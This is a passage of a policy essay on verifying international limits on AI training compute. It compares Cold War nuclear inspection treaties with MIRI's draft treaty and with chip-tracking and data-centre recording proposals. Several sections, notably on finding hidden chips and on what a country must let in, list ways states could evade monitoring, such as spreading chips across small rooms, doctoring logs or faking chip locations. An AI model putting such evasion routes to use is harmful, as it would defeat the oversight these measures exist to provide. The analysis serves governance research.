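A compute treaty could also forbid members to pass laws that let them refuse inspections, as American law does. Congress could pass such a law anyway, and no international court could force a repeal. The other members would be left with roughly what the Europeans did in 1999, when they closed their own plants to inspectors until the Americans opened theirs. That worked tolerably well for a late American declaration about industrial chemicals, but in a dispute over military AI it could leave every country's data centres uninspected.

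## Arms treaties between Washington and Moscow

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, limited their nuclear weapons by treaty and sent their own officers to inspect each other's bases, rather than relying on an international organisation as the chemical weapons ban does. Neither government could expect a court or the Security Council, where both have a veto, to punish cheating. The treaties covered the weapons that both guarded most closely, so they are the best evidence that a state will let a rival inspect its military.

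### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 Washington and Moscow were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so Washington wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites in the Soviet Union. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year. Washington had lowered its request from ten to seven, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*. Daley describes both sides' numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that officials in the Kennedy administration also disagreed among themselves about how many visits they needed.

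The difference between three and seven inspections mattered. Suppose seismometers picked up 50 unexplained tremors a year and inspectors chose among them at random. If one tremor was a secret test, inspectors would have a 6% chance of visiting its site with three inspections and a 14% chance with seven. If ten were tests, the chance of visiting at least one would be about 50% with three inspections and 81% with seven.

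In April, Washington and London proposed about 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year, according to a newspaper story of the time, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*. By July Khrushchev had withdrawn his own offer. He told the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, that he would not accept even one inspection, though he would still allow "black boxes", or automatic seismic stations, according to the State Department's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*. His refusal fits the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe between checking compliance and exposing secrets.

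In August 1963, the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspections, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Both superpowers went on testing underground for more than 25 years. Negotiators who can't agree on inspections for a compute limit could reach a similar compromise that covers the large commercial clusters satellites can find but leaves out military ones.

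### Inspectors at the factory gate

By 1987 Moscow was willing to accept inspectors. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear and conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had to eliminate 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

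Each country also let up to 30 of the other's inspectors live permanently outside the gates of a missile plant, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Votkinsk could still make a longer-range missile, the SS-25, whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20, so inspectors there patrolled the perimeter and examined railcars as they left. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often brought up how the Americans were treating Soviet inspectors at Magna, and the American officers in charge regularly flew there to find out.

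The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as planned, but the ban remained. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. American officials eventually said they believed Russia had flown the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and then over shorter distances from a mobile launcher. Russia said the missile's range was only 480 kilometres and complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles.

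After five years of argument failed to resolve the dispute over a Russian missile, the United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty on 2 August 2019. It tested a previously banned type of missile 16 days later. The United States had detected what it considered a violation without inspectors, but it had no way to make Russia give up the missile.

### What New START limited

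After the INF Treaty ended, one agreement still limited the two countries' nuclear arsenals. New START, in force from February 2011, covered the long-range weapons with which each could strike the other's territory. It gave both countries seven years to get below three ceilings:

| Ceiling | What counted towards it |
|---|---|
| 1,550 warheads | Every warhead on a deployed missile, plus one for each deployed bomber |
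| 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Land-based and submarine-launched missiles in their launchers, and nuclear-armed heavy bombers |
| 800 launchers and bombers in total | The launchers and bombers in use, plus those in reserve |

The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, prepared for the US Senate, explains that the third ceiling stopped either country from keeping a large reserve of empty launchers that it could quickly fill if the treaty collapsed. The ceilings did not cover stored warheads or short-range weapons, and they counted each bomber as one warhead although it could carry many.

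Each country gave the other a database of its missiles, launchers and bombers, and updated it every six months. Every missile and bomber had a permanent identifier, which inspectors could compare with the database. After taking a missile out of its silo, a country had five days to report the change. Each country also had to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left the factory, which gave the other side's satellites a chance to follow it.

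New START let each side make ten inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other declared sites, such as storage depots and repair plants. The Heritage Foundation's *New START*, a critical review by a conservative think tank, says that only two of the verification provisions it lists from the previous treaty, START, survived relatively intact. New START dropped START's inspections of suspect sites and its permanent monitors at missile factories. However, while START assigned each type of missile a standard number of warheads, New START let inspectors check how many a missile actually carried, which the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* considers a significant improvement.

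### Counting warheads under covers

To check a warhead count, a Russian inspector had to stand within a few metres of an American nuclear weapon, or an American next to a Russian one, without learning how it was built. The *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* sets out the procedure in detail. For a missile in a silo it could go like this:

1. A team of up to ten inspectors landed and had four hours to name the base it wanted to visit. Within another hour, the base had to stop moving missiles or working on warheads.
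2. The hosts took the team to the base within 24 hours of its choice and declared how many warheads each missile carried. The team leader then picked one missile.
3. Inspectors used satellite positioning to confirm that they were at the right silo. They watched it while a crew removed the missile's front section, which held the warheads.
4. The crew prepared the front section out of sight, in a room that inspectors had already searched. Inspectors watched or sealed the exits.
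5. The crew put a separate cover over each warhead. Inspectors had seen the covers beforehand and measured the rigid ones.
6. Each inspector had up to 15 minutes to look at the covered front section, from no more than five metres away, and count.
7. Inspectors checked the room again for any warheads the crew had taken off and hidden.

A missile can also carry decoys or ballast. If the hosts said that an object was not nuclear, they had to satisfy the inspectors, and could use a neutron detector to do so. They usually started by taking two background readings at least 50 metres from the missile's front section. If the average was b neutrons, the object passed when its own average reading was no higher than

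b + 4√b

If the background count was 100, the limit was 140. Random counts vary by roughly their square root, here 10, so a harmless object would exceed the limit only about once in 30,000 tests, while the plutonium in a warhead should push the count well above it. The hosts used the detector on objects they had declared harmless, and could shield or move the real warheads, so the readings revealed very little about the warheads' design.

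Although inspectors checked only one missile per visit, large violations were risky. Suppose a country secretly added a warhead to 40 of its 400 missiles. If inspectors chose ten missiles at random each year, they would have a 65% chance of finding an altered one within a year and an 88% chance within two. If the country altered only four missiles, the chance in the first year would be about 10%, but four extra warheads would hardly matter among 1,550. Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary in the negotiations, told senators that the inspections would deter cheating because each side would know that the other could uncover discrepancies, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*.

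### From full inspections to no treaty

The system worked much as intended for nine years. Each country used all 18 of its inspections in 2011, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. By early 2021, the two countries had carried out 328 inspections in total and exchanged 21,727 notifications, according to FAS's *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*. The pandemic halted inspections in March 2020, so they must have used almost their entire allowance until then. When the ceilings took effect in February 2018, the United States reported 1,350 deployed warheads and Russia reported 1,444, according to NTI's *New START Treaty*.

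Inspections never resumed. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia barred American inspectors, saying that Western travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States. On 21 February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, though Russia promised to stay within the treaty's limits and keep announcing missile tests. The United States called the suspension unlawful and in June stopped sending Russia data and notifications.

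Without inspections, American officials could still estimate Russia's warhead numbers, though with less certainty. In January 2023 the State Department said it could not certify that Russia was complying. But it thought Russia had probably been under the warhead ceiling at the end of 2022, and that any earlier excess was not militarily significant, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and the two countries had already used the single five-year extension it allowed. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Putin had offered to keep observing the ceilings while they negotiated, but President Trump declined and his administration called for a wider deal that included China. Two days after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported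 handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

When those six months were up, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that no dialogue was under way and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but by December they had not begun negotiating limits.

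### What kept the two sides within the limits

New START had no independent body to rule on disputes. A joint commission met in Geneva to discuss complaints, but it could act only if both countries agreed. If one country deployed a new kind of weapon and the other argued that the treaty covered it, the first had to try to resolve the dispute but could keep deploying the weapon in the meantime.

The treaties relied heavily on reciprocity for enforcement. A country that refused inspectors or withheld data could expect to lose its own access to the other's bases and records. This penalty works only while both sides value the access. After Russia gave it up, the United States responded in kind, but this did not bring the inspectors back and left each government knowing less about the other.

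Satellites made cheating harder to hide. Under the treaty, each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or conceal weapons from them, apart from normal concealment practices at missile bases. Those promises ended when the treaty expired. Satellite images can be used to count silos, submarines and bombers, but not the warheads inside a missile.

Either country could also leave on three months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests". This discouraged violations, because a country that cheated risked freeing its rival from the same limits. The threat of withdrawal worked poorly in the INF dispute, perhaps because Russia wanted the missile more than it feared new American ones. Domestic opponents can also use the threat for other purposes, as in 2014, when the US House of Representatives voted to block money for carrying out New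 START until Russia complied with other agreements.

Countries can show restraint for a while without a formal treaty. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped nuclear testing in 1958 while they negotiated a treaty, and the informal moratorium held for nearly three years, according to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023). It ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. An informal pause in AI training could end just as suddenly, and a rival would be less likely to notice because training runs don't produce seismic waves as nuclear tests do.

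### Missiles compared with chips

The two nuclear powers were roughly, but never exactly, equal when they signed these treaties, and each could destroy the other whatever happened. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting* reports that in February 2011 the United States had 1,800 deployed warheads on 882 missiles and bombers, and Russia had 1,537 on 521. Russia was already below both ceilings, while the United States had to withdraw about a fifth of its missiles and bombers. States will evidently accept unequal cuts if they get something they want. In the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States, but it badly wanted American Pershing II missiles out of West Germany.

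The gap is much wider in AI, where the United States has about seven times as much of the recently added computing power as China. If both had to stay within China's total, the United States would lose about six-sevenths of its own. A cap on the size of each training run would let it keep its chips, but it would still have to stop using them to extend its lead. Nuclear powers could also limit their arsenals without risking defeat, because their submarines at sea would survive a first strike. The country leading in AI would have no such assurance if AI could give one country a permanent advantage.

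Missiles were also few and easy to recognise, and unlike chips they had only one purpose. Hundreds of launchers, most of them enormous, are far easier to track than the equivalent of 20 million H100 chips. Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of American, Chinese and other researchers, look at how governments could turn AI goals into concrete claims that others can check (*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026)). A claim such as "these chips did not train a forbidden model" is harder to check by inspecting the hardware than "this missile carries three warheads".

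Chips and data centres can be counted too. Chips could carry identifiers, as the missiles did, and owners could report moving them. This could work well for a limit on how many chips a government may hold. New START similarly limited launchers, including empty ones. But such a limit would also restrict harmless uses of AI, so governments and companies would probably resist it more than a cap on large training runs.

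Inspectors also counted warheads they weren't allowed to see. Although the two militaries distrusted each other, they agreed on covers, sealed rooms and a neutron test that checked only one thing. A yes-or-no test of a data centre's FLOP would work similarly, but it would need to catch much smaller violations, because while a few hidden warheads made no difference to the nuclear balance, a single hidden training run could produce the model that the treaty was meant to prevent.

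Speed may be the hardest difference to overcome. New START set its ceilings in 2010, and they still made sense when it expired almost sixteen years later. Its seven-year deadline for reductions would be useless for AI, because the computing power added each quarter would grow roughly 650-fold in that time if it kept doubling every nine months. A government could also abandon limits on computing power much faster than limits on warheads. Returning stored warheads to a whole missile force would probably take years, and satellites might detect some of the work. A government that kept 100,000 H100s under a compute treaty could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP 29 days after deciding to leave.

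## A draft treaty to cap the size of training runs

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, published a draft treaty that would stop governments as well as companies from training large AI models. Scher and colleagues, who wrote it, want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all mental tasks, until someone knows how to build it safely. The treaty would cap training far below current practice and put nearly every AI chip under inspection. A companion version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, explains that members of Congress had asked for concrete proposals. It also says "We are not policy experts", and the authors call many of their numbers guesses. A conference version published in July 2026 keeps the same thresholds.

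### What the draft would ban

Under the draft treaty, no member could train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP or let anyone else do so on its territory. GPT-6 Astra took an estimated 940 times as much, and even China's DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much. Companies could keep running their existing models and train them further with up to 10^23 FLOP. The treaty can't ban the old models outright, because developers have released the weights of many of them and nobody can recall those copies.

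A developer would need permission for a training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, but not for a smaller one. It would have to show its training code, its data and an estimate of the compute to the Coalition Technical Body, a new international staff. American and Chinese inspectors would then visit the site, and either country's inspectors could refuse permission. The developer could use only training methods on an approved list, and the technical body could pause the run if the model began to look dangerous.

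The draft counts the operations a chip performs or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher, so a developer can't get under the ceiling by using less precise numbers.

Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared site open to inspectors. The limit is about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, based on 990 trillion for each H100. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. H100s often come in servers of eight, so an owner could keep two servers in an undeclared office but not three. Machines in different places would count as one cluster if they worked on the same job or shared a link faster than 25 gigabits per second.

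Inspectors would also follow every new chip from the factory to its data centre. A factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

### Armies and intelligence agencies

Each member promises not to conduct a forbidden training run itself, and this promise covers its army and intelligence services. The draft has no national-security exclusion. It also presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so a defence ministry couldn't excuse a large run by saying the model was only for logistics.

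The Director-General, who heads the technical body, could exempt activities judged safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, and an exempt training run could exceed 10^24 FLOP. Military work is not among the examples, but the list is open-ended. The United States and China could each veto an exemption, so neither country's military could get one unless the other country agreed.

At facilities that matter to national security, including military sites, the technical body could rely more on automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less physical access. Scher and colleagues expect some armies and intelligence agencies to want no monitoring at all, and offer this arrangement as a compromise, though they admit that other members may think it unfair. If the technical body couldn't tell what a site's chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off, even at a sensitive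 site.

The compromise depends on equipment that doesn't exist yet. The authors think current chips have too many security flaws for anyone to monitor them remotely against their owner's wishes, and they expect good solutions to take another two to five years. Until then, chips would have to be monitored by inspectors on site or switched off. An intelligence agency would probably press the technical body to accept weaker monitoring rather than admit Chinese or American inspectors or shut down its AI clusters.

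### Two members with a veto

An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. The council would act by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions.

Suppose the United States suspects China of hiding a cluster. China has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If the explanation is inadequate, the United States can request a challenge inspection, but the council can't approve one without China's vote. If China agrees, it must admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials can search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. If the inspectors find the chips, the council decides whether China broke the agreement, which also requires China's vote. The draft doesn't require a council member under suspicion to step aside, so the United States could block the same decisions if it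 were accused.

These inspections are modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. An inspection under the convention goes ahead unless its council votes to stop it, whereas one under the draft needs votes from both Washington and Beijing to start. Either government can therefore block an inspection, but a country outside the draft's council can't stop one that both have ordered on its territory.

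The United States and China could also rewrite the treaty. Amendments take effect as soon as the council agrees on them, and the other members may only make suggestions. The two governments could therefore raise the cap for themselves and keep it at 10^24 FLOP for everyone else. The technical body must also give both governments all the information it collects, unfiltered, while other members have no such right.

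However, neither power could change the rules alone. An American laboratory that wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP would need a Chinese inspector's written approval, which goes further than anything Washington accepted under New START. The two council members would have strict obligations to each other but few to other countries.

Scher and colleagues defend this as a reflection of where power lies. They also argue that AI changes quickly and that a small council can change the rules quickly too. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to a defensive military alliance between former rivals facing an urgent common threat, and criticises the more usual comparison with non-proliferation treaties. Yet the draft sorts countries into tiers, a feature of the NPT that many governments resent. It improves on the NPT in one respect, since the two leading powers accept the same ceiling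 as everyone else from the first day. Britain, France, India and Russia might still balk at letting two other countries decide who gets inspected.

### Finding the chips

To find clusters above the limit, governments would first require owners to report them, then compare the reports with several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei and server makers such as Dell. Scher and colleagues think this would also help expose secret state projects, because even a classified programme probably bought its chips from a company that kept records.

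In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use Epoch AI's data to show how many AI chips records might account for. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, of which a thousand hidden chips would be 0.1%.

The United States could also check more of the records on its own than China could. It could check Nvidia's sales itself but would need China's help to check Huawei's. China would depend on American companies for nearly all the records, including Google's records of the chips it designs for its own use.

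Satellites can find large sites without anyone's permission. A site with 10,000 H100s would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs large cooling equipment. Only 3% of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres in the United States have a cooling tower, so such a small building with one would stand out. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program for classifying satellite images that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that. A site with 1,000 chips is harder to spot because it can use the same kind of chillers as hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

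Electricity records have similar limits. A constant load of 10 megawatts stands out, but aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw power around the clock, so someone would have to visit the sites to tell them apart. A foreign government would need the local utility's cooperation to see the records. A state that wanted to hide a large site would also do more than leave it unlabelled. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. Their 10,000-chip figure rests on a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better.

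Below that size, insiders are probably the best source of information. A hidden data centre needs builders, cooling engineers and AI researchers, and any of them might report it. The draft would void secrecy contracts that stopped them, forbid retaliation and offer asylum to them and their families. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as more useful for checking on a foreign state than for searching at home, where a government can use sales records, inspections and the police. They also suggest incentives for people who own small numbers of chips, such as buying the chips or offering cheap electricity at a monitored site.

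Under the proposed timetable, inspectors would reach clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. It allows two years to find clusters of between 16 and 100 chips, but the treaty text gives members only 120 days to declare them all. Many members would probably miss the 120-day deadline without meaning to cheat, which would make deliberate cheating harder to spot.

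### How long a hidden cluster would need

The 16-chip limit is meant to make forbidden training too slow to be worthwhile on chips that nobody monitors. Take the earlier assumptions of 10^15 FLOP per second per chip and 40% of peak. Sixteen chips then perform 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second, and they need

10^24 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.56 × 10^8 seconds

or about five years, to reach the ceiling. Larger clusters get there much sooner:

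| Hidden H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | What a satellite might notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years | Nothing |
| 100 | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days | Ordinary air conditioning |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | Chillers like a supermarket's |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | Cooling equipment too large for the building |

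Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips would take two years to reach the draft treaty's cap on training, and 1,000 chips would take 11.7 days. They assume that the chips run at 50% of their peak speed and use 8-bit arithmetic, which is about twice as fast as 16-bit.

By either calculation, 16 chips are too few for a government that wants to move quickly, while 1,000 are enough and satellites would probably miss them. The draft therefore relies on records and informants to find clusters of that size. A violator could also spread 1,000 chips over 63 rooms, with no more than 16 in each, and link them over the internet. The draft forbids this, but inspectors might struggle to detect it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who co-wrote the draft, suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but concedes that a competent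 adversary might evade the providers' checks.

The limit on further training looks easier to break. The treaty would let anyone keep 16 H100s without declaring them, and those chips could train a downloaded model with another 10^23 FLOP in about six months, or ten weeks on the paper's assumptions. Memory would be an obstacle with the largest models. Barnett estimates that the weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which would nearly fill the fast memory of 16 H100s and leave little room for training.

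A low cluster limit greatly helps inspectors at hidden sites, though, because they only have to find more than 16 chips. At a declared data centre, they must work out what thousands of chips have been computing, which the next sections cover. A violator would also find it much harder to carry 125 servers past guards searching every vehicle than to stop a training run.

The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country unless the council changes the number, so inspectors need to know which buildings to visit. If 200 buildings looked equally suspicious and one held the chips, 20 inspections would have a 10% chance of reaching it. The inspections would therefore be useful mainly for confirming reports from spies or whistleblowers.

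Satellite monitoring alone could be enough to enforce a higher ceiling. A site with just under 10,000 chips could complete about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, so it would need nearly eight years to reach 10^27. Koopmanschap and Barten list two other proposals with a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, and a third with 10^25. A ceiling of 10^27 would be easier to verify, but it is above the largest estimated run so far. On its own, it would not have stopped any known model, and it would allow the models that MIRI most wants to prevent.

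### A ceiling that has to keep falling

If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of r each year, a ceiling has to fall just as fast to keep out the same models:

ceiling after t years = 10^24 ÷ r^t

Scher and colleagues use an estimate of r = 3. At that rate, the ceiling would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP after two years and 4 × 10^21 after five. The last figure is below the draft's current reporting threshold. Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60. At 60, the ceiling would have to fall to 1.7 × 10^22 after one year.

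The cluster limit would have to shrink too. At r = 3, a limit equivalent to 16 H100s today would fall to fewer than two in two years and to about the power of a gaming computer in four. The authors doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

Progress is also uneven. The authors cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. That equals nearly two years of ordinary progress, and a treaty's staff might have little warning of the next such jump.

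The draft treaty addresses this objection by letting members revise the thresholds. The technical body would test the models that developers train legally, to see whether a given amount of compute was producing more capable ones. In an emergency the Director-General could lower the ceiling immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

Scher and colleagues present the need for consensus as a safeguard against pressure to relax the rules, but it also lets either the United States or China block a stricter rule. If they can't agree, the cap stays the same while the models it allows get better, so a deadlock would favour whichever country wanted more capable AI.

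This is why the draft also restricts research, which the authors call "controversial and normally a bad idea". It would ban or monitor work on more efficient training, training spread across many sites, and better AI chips and ways of making them. Members couldn't fund, teach or publish banned research. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, follow their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The authors estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps hundreds of them critical, so a government would have trouble secretly recruiting many of them.

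Government research is again the hard case. Barnett expects states that refuse to open military data centres to refuse to open classified research programmes too. Even a state with no such programme would have to let its rival check that it had none, and a few people working on an idea would be much harder to check than a building full of chips.

AI that can do research would weaken these restrictions further. The draft's authors mostly left inference alone because they didn't think the models that existed then could do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence simply by running. Less than a year later, Barnett wrote that AI companies were racing to automate their own research. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and once it exists, nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy. If such a model could improve AI by itself, inspectors would have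 to monitor what small clusters were running, in addition to large training runs.

### Leaving, and the use of force

A member could leave on 12 months' notice, four times as long as New START required. Before leaving, it would have to give up or disable every covered cluster and its chipmaking equipment. The United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, would have to disable it or hand it to a recipient approved by the council, and therefore by China. A government that left to race ahead would surely keep its chips and ignore the notice period.

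The authors considered stronger barriers to withdrawal. The two powers could each hold a switch that permanently disabled the other's clusters, make chips that need regular approval from several countries to keep working, or put their data centres in third countries that could seize them. The draft includes none of these, though it allows the council to require remote shut-off.

The draft treaty relies on force as a last resort. Any member with credible evidence that a state is working towards superintelligence in violation of the limits could take "Protective Actions", including sabotage by hackers and military strikes on data centres. The member should try sanctions and the UN Security Council first, unless the danger is urgent. It must explain its reasons publicly, limit harm to civilians and stop when the threat has ended. The other members agree not to retaliate. The treaty also allows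 these actions against countries that have left it or never joined.

A member could attack without the council's permission. The council would review the attack afterwards, but the United States and China could each veto criticism of their own attacks. The draft presumes that unauthorised training above the limits is aimed at superintelligence, so a run of 10^24 FLOP, small by today's standards, could be legal grounds for bombing. The main restraint would be the requirement that an attack be necessary and proportionate.

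Scher and colleagues reply that a state that feared extinction would attack anyway, and that clear rules would make a misunderstanding less likely. They cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet computer virus that destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and the strikes on Iran in 2025. Neither country had nuclear weapons. North Korea does, but they cite it only as a target of sanctions, which they acknowledge didn't stop it. Chinese leaders might well doubt that an American president would risk nuclear war by bombing a data centre near Beijing.

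Barnett answers that leaders frightened enough to halt their own AI development would probably be frightened enough to enforce the halt. That is plausible when they sign, but a country is most likely to cheat if its leaders have stopped believing in the danger, and they may then assume that their rival's leaders have too.

The threat of force also conflicts with the need for disclosure. Members would give the technical body the location of every large cluster, and it would pass the list to Washington and Beijing. The proposal treats it as an advantage that chips in declared sites are easier to destroy. A country that distrusts either power would see the list as a set of targets. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, such access could easily exceed what a state can safely allow.

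### An earlier draft without a council

In 2023 Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, and the policy researcher Akash Wasil drafted a shorter treaty with the same ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. It would also regulate systems above 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of MIRI's monitoring threshold. Its ban explicitly covers "civilian or military" AI. It would also prohibit owning or using a system above the ceiling, so companies would have to shut down many models that MIRI's draft would let them keep.

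Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty would treat its members more equally. All of them would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ceiling, and neither the United States nor China would have a special vote. But the draft leaves inspections and the enforcement agency to later negotiations, where that equality would be hard to keep because the countries with the most chips would have the most to bargain with. A member could also leave on six months' notice. Miotti may have since come to favour a higher ceiling. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a 2025 plan by Miotti and colleagues would ban training only above 10^27 FLOP.

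### The price, and who would pay it

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead, risking leaks of secrets to inspectors, and hurting industry and financial markets. The halt could last for decades. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these drawbacks. People who think the chance is much lower, or that companies will learn to control advanced AI as they build it, have little reason to accept them.

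The authors also admit that governments could abuse the power to track chips and question researchers. They reply that without a treaty, one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence and, through it, everyone else. This reply assumes someone can control a superintelligence, which the authors think is unlikely on the current path. Their case against the race doesn't depend on this argument, and their promises of narrow powers and outside oversight address the worry about surveillance more directly.

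Scher and colleagues at MIRI acknowledge that neither Washington nor Beijing is worried enough to sign. They reply that many policies lack political support until it suddenly appears, and suggest that a crisis or a near miss could change minds. They propose starting with smaller steps, such as secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs. They also point to some public support. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

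Waiting for a crisis before signing a treaty could make the cap harder to enforce. Barnett thinks a state that refuses inspectors could later change its mind, but that progress in algorithms is almost impossible to reverse. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, a treaty signed in November 2028 would need a ceiling of about 4 × 10^22 FLOP to restrict capabilities as much as 10^24 FLOP would have in November 2025. Sixteen hidden chips could reach that lower ceiling in about ten weeks.

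## Checking declared work against a record of a data centre's traffic

After inspectors find a data centre and count its chips, they still need a record of what the chips computed before the visit. In the most developed proposals, the operator declares all its work while equipment at the site records the data going in and out. Inspectors later repeat a random part of the work and check whether the results match those declared. Researchers call the party that must show it complied the "prover" and the party that checks the "verifier".

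### Snapshots inside the chip

An early version of this idea kept the record in the chips. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so during training each chip holds a piece of the model's weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that each chip's built-in software copy this piece at random moments, about once every ten days in one example, and store a hash of it. A hash is a short string computed from a file. Anyone who has the file can compute the same hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from it. The moments have to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each copy.

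The owner would also keep a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. When inspectors found a hash on a chip, the owner would have to produce the transcript of the run that created it. Each hash covers millions or billions of numbers, so inventing a different transcript that produced exactly the same numbers should be very hard. Inspectors could have the chips sent to a neutral site instead of entering the building.

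Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could catch a run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world within 30 days, with 90% probability. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. The estimate assumes 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, which together is somewhat more computing power than the world had at the end of 2025. It also covers only runs that reach at least twice the limit. By the same formula, enforcing the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would take about 2,300 inspectors.

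The chipmaker writes the software that takes the snapshots, so China would have to trust Nvidia's software and the United States would have to trust Huawei's. Shavit also found no reliable way for a chip to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and so would leave some chips unmonitored. The guarantee would cover only the chips that the owner agreed to open to monitoring, and a defence ministry would presumably want its own chips exempted.

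### What a country has to let in

Wasil and colleagues sort ten ways of checking on AI development by what the inspected country must accept, and list ways to evade each.

| What the country must accept | Methods | Ways to evade them |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Satellite and heat images, whistleblowers, energy use, customs records, financial records | Building underground or inside a power plant, using shell companies, making chips at home |
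| Inspectors | Visits to data centres, chip factories and AI developers | Hiding equipment, doctoring logs, moving the work to an organisation that isn't registered as a developer |
| Rules on chip design | Chips that report their location or a forbidden use | Altering the chips or their software, faking locations, spreading training over many sites |

The methods that need no access can find large buildings and unusual purchases, but they reveal little about software. Wasil and colleagues think that even inspectors who visit data centres will probably detect forbidden training only if the chips keep logs of their activity. They suggest giving inspectors just enough access to rule out a forbidden run, without showing them what the chips were doing instead.

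### Declaring, recording and repeating

Two later proposals try to provide that limited access with equipment outside the chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out the general method, and Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a recorder for it. Combined, the process would go like this:

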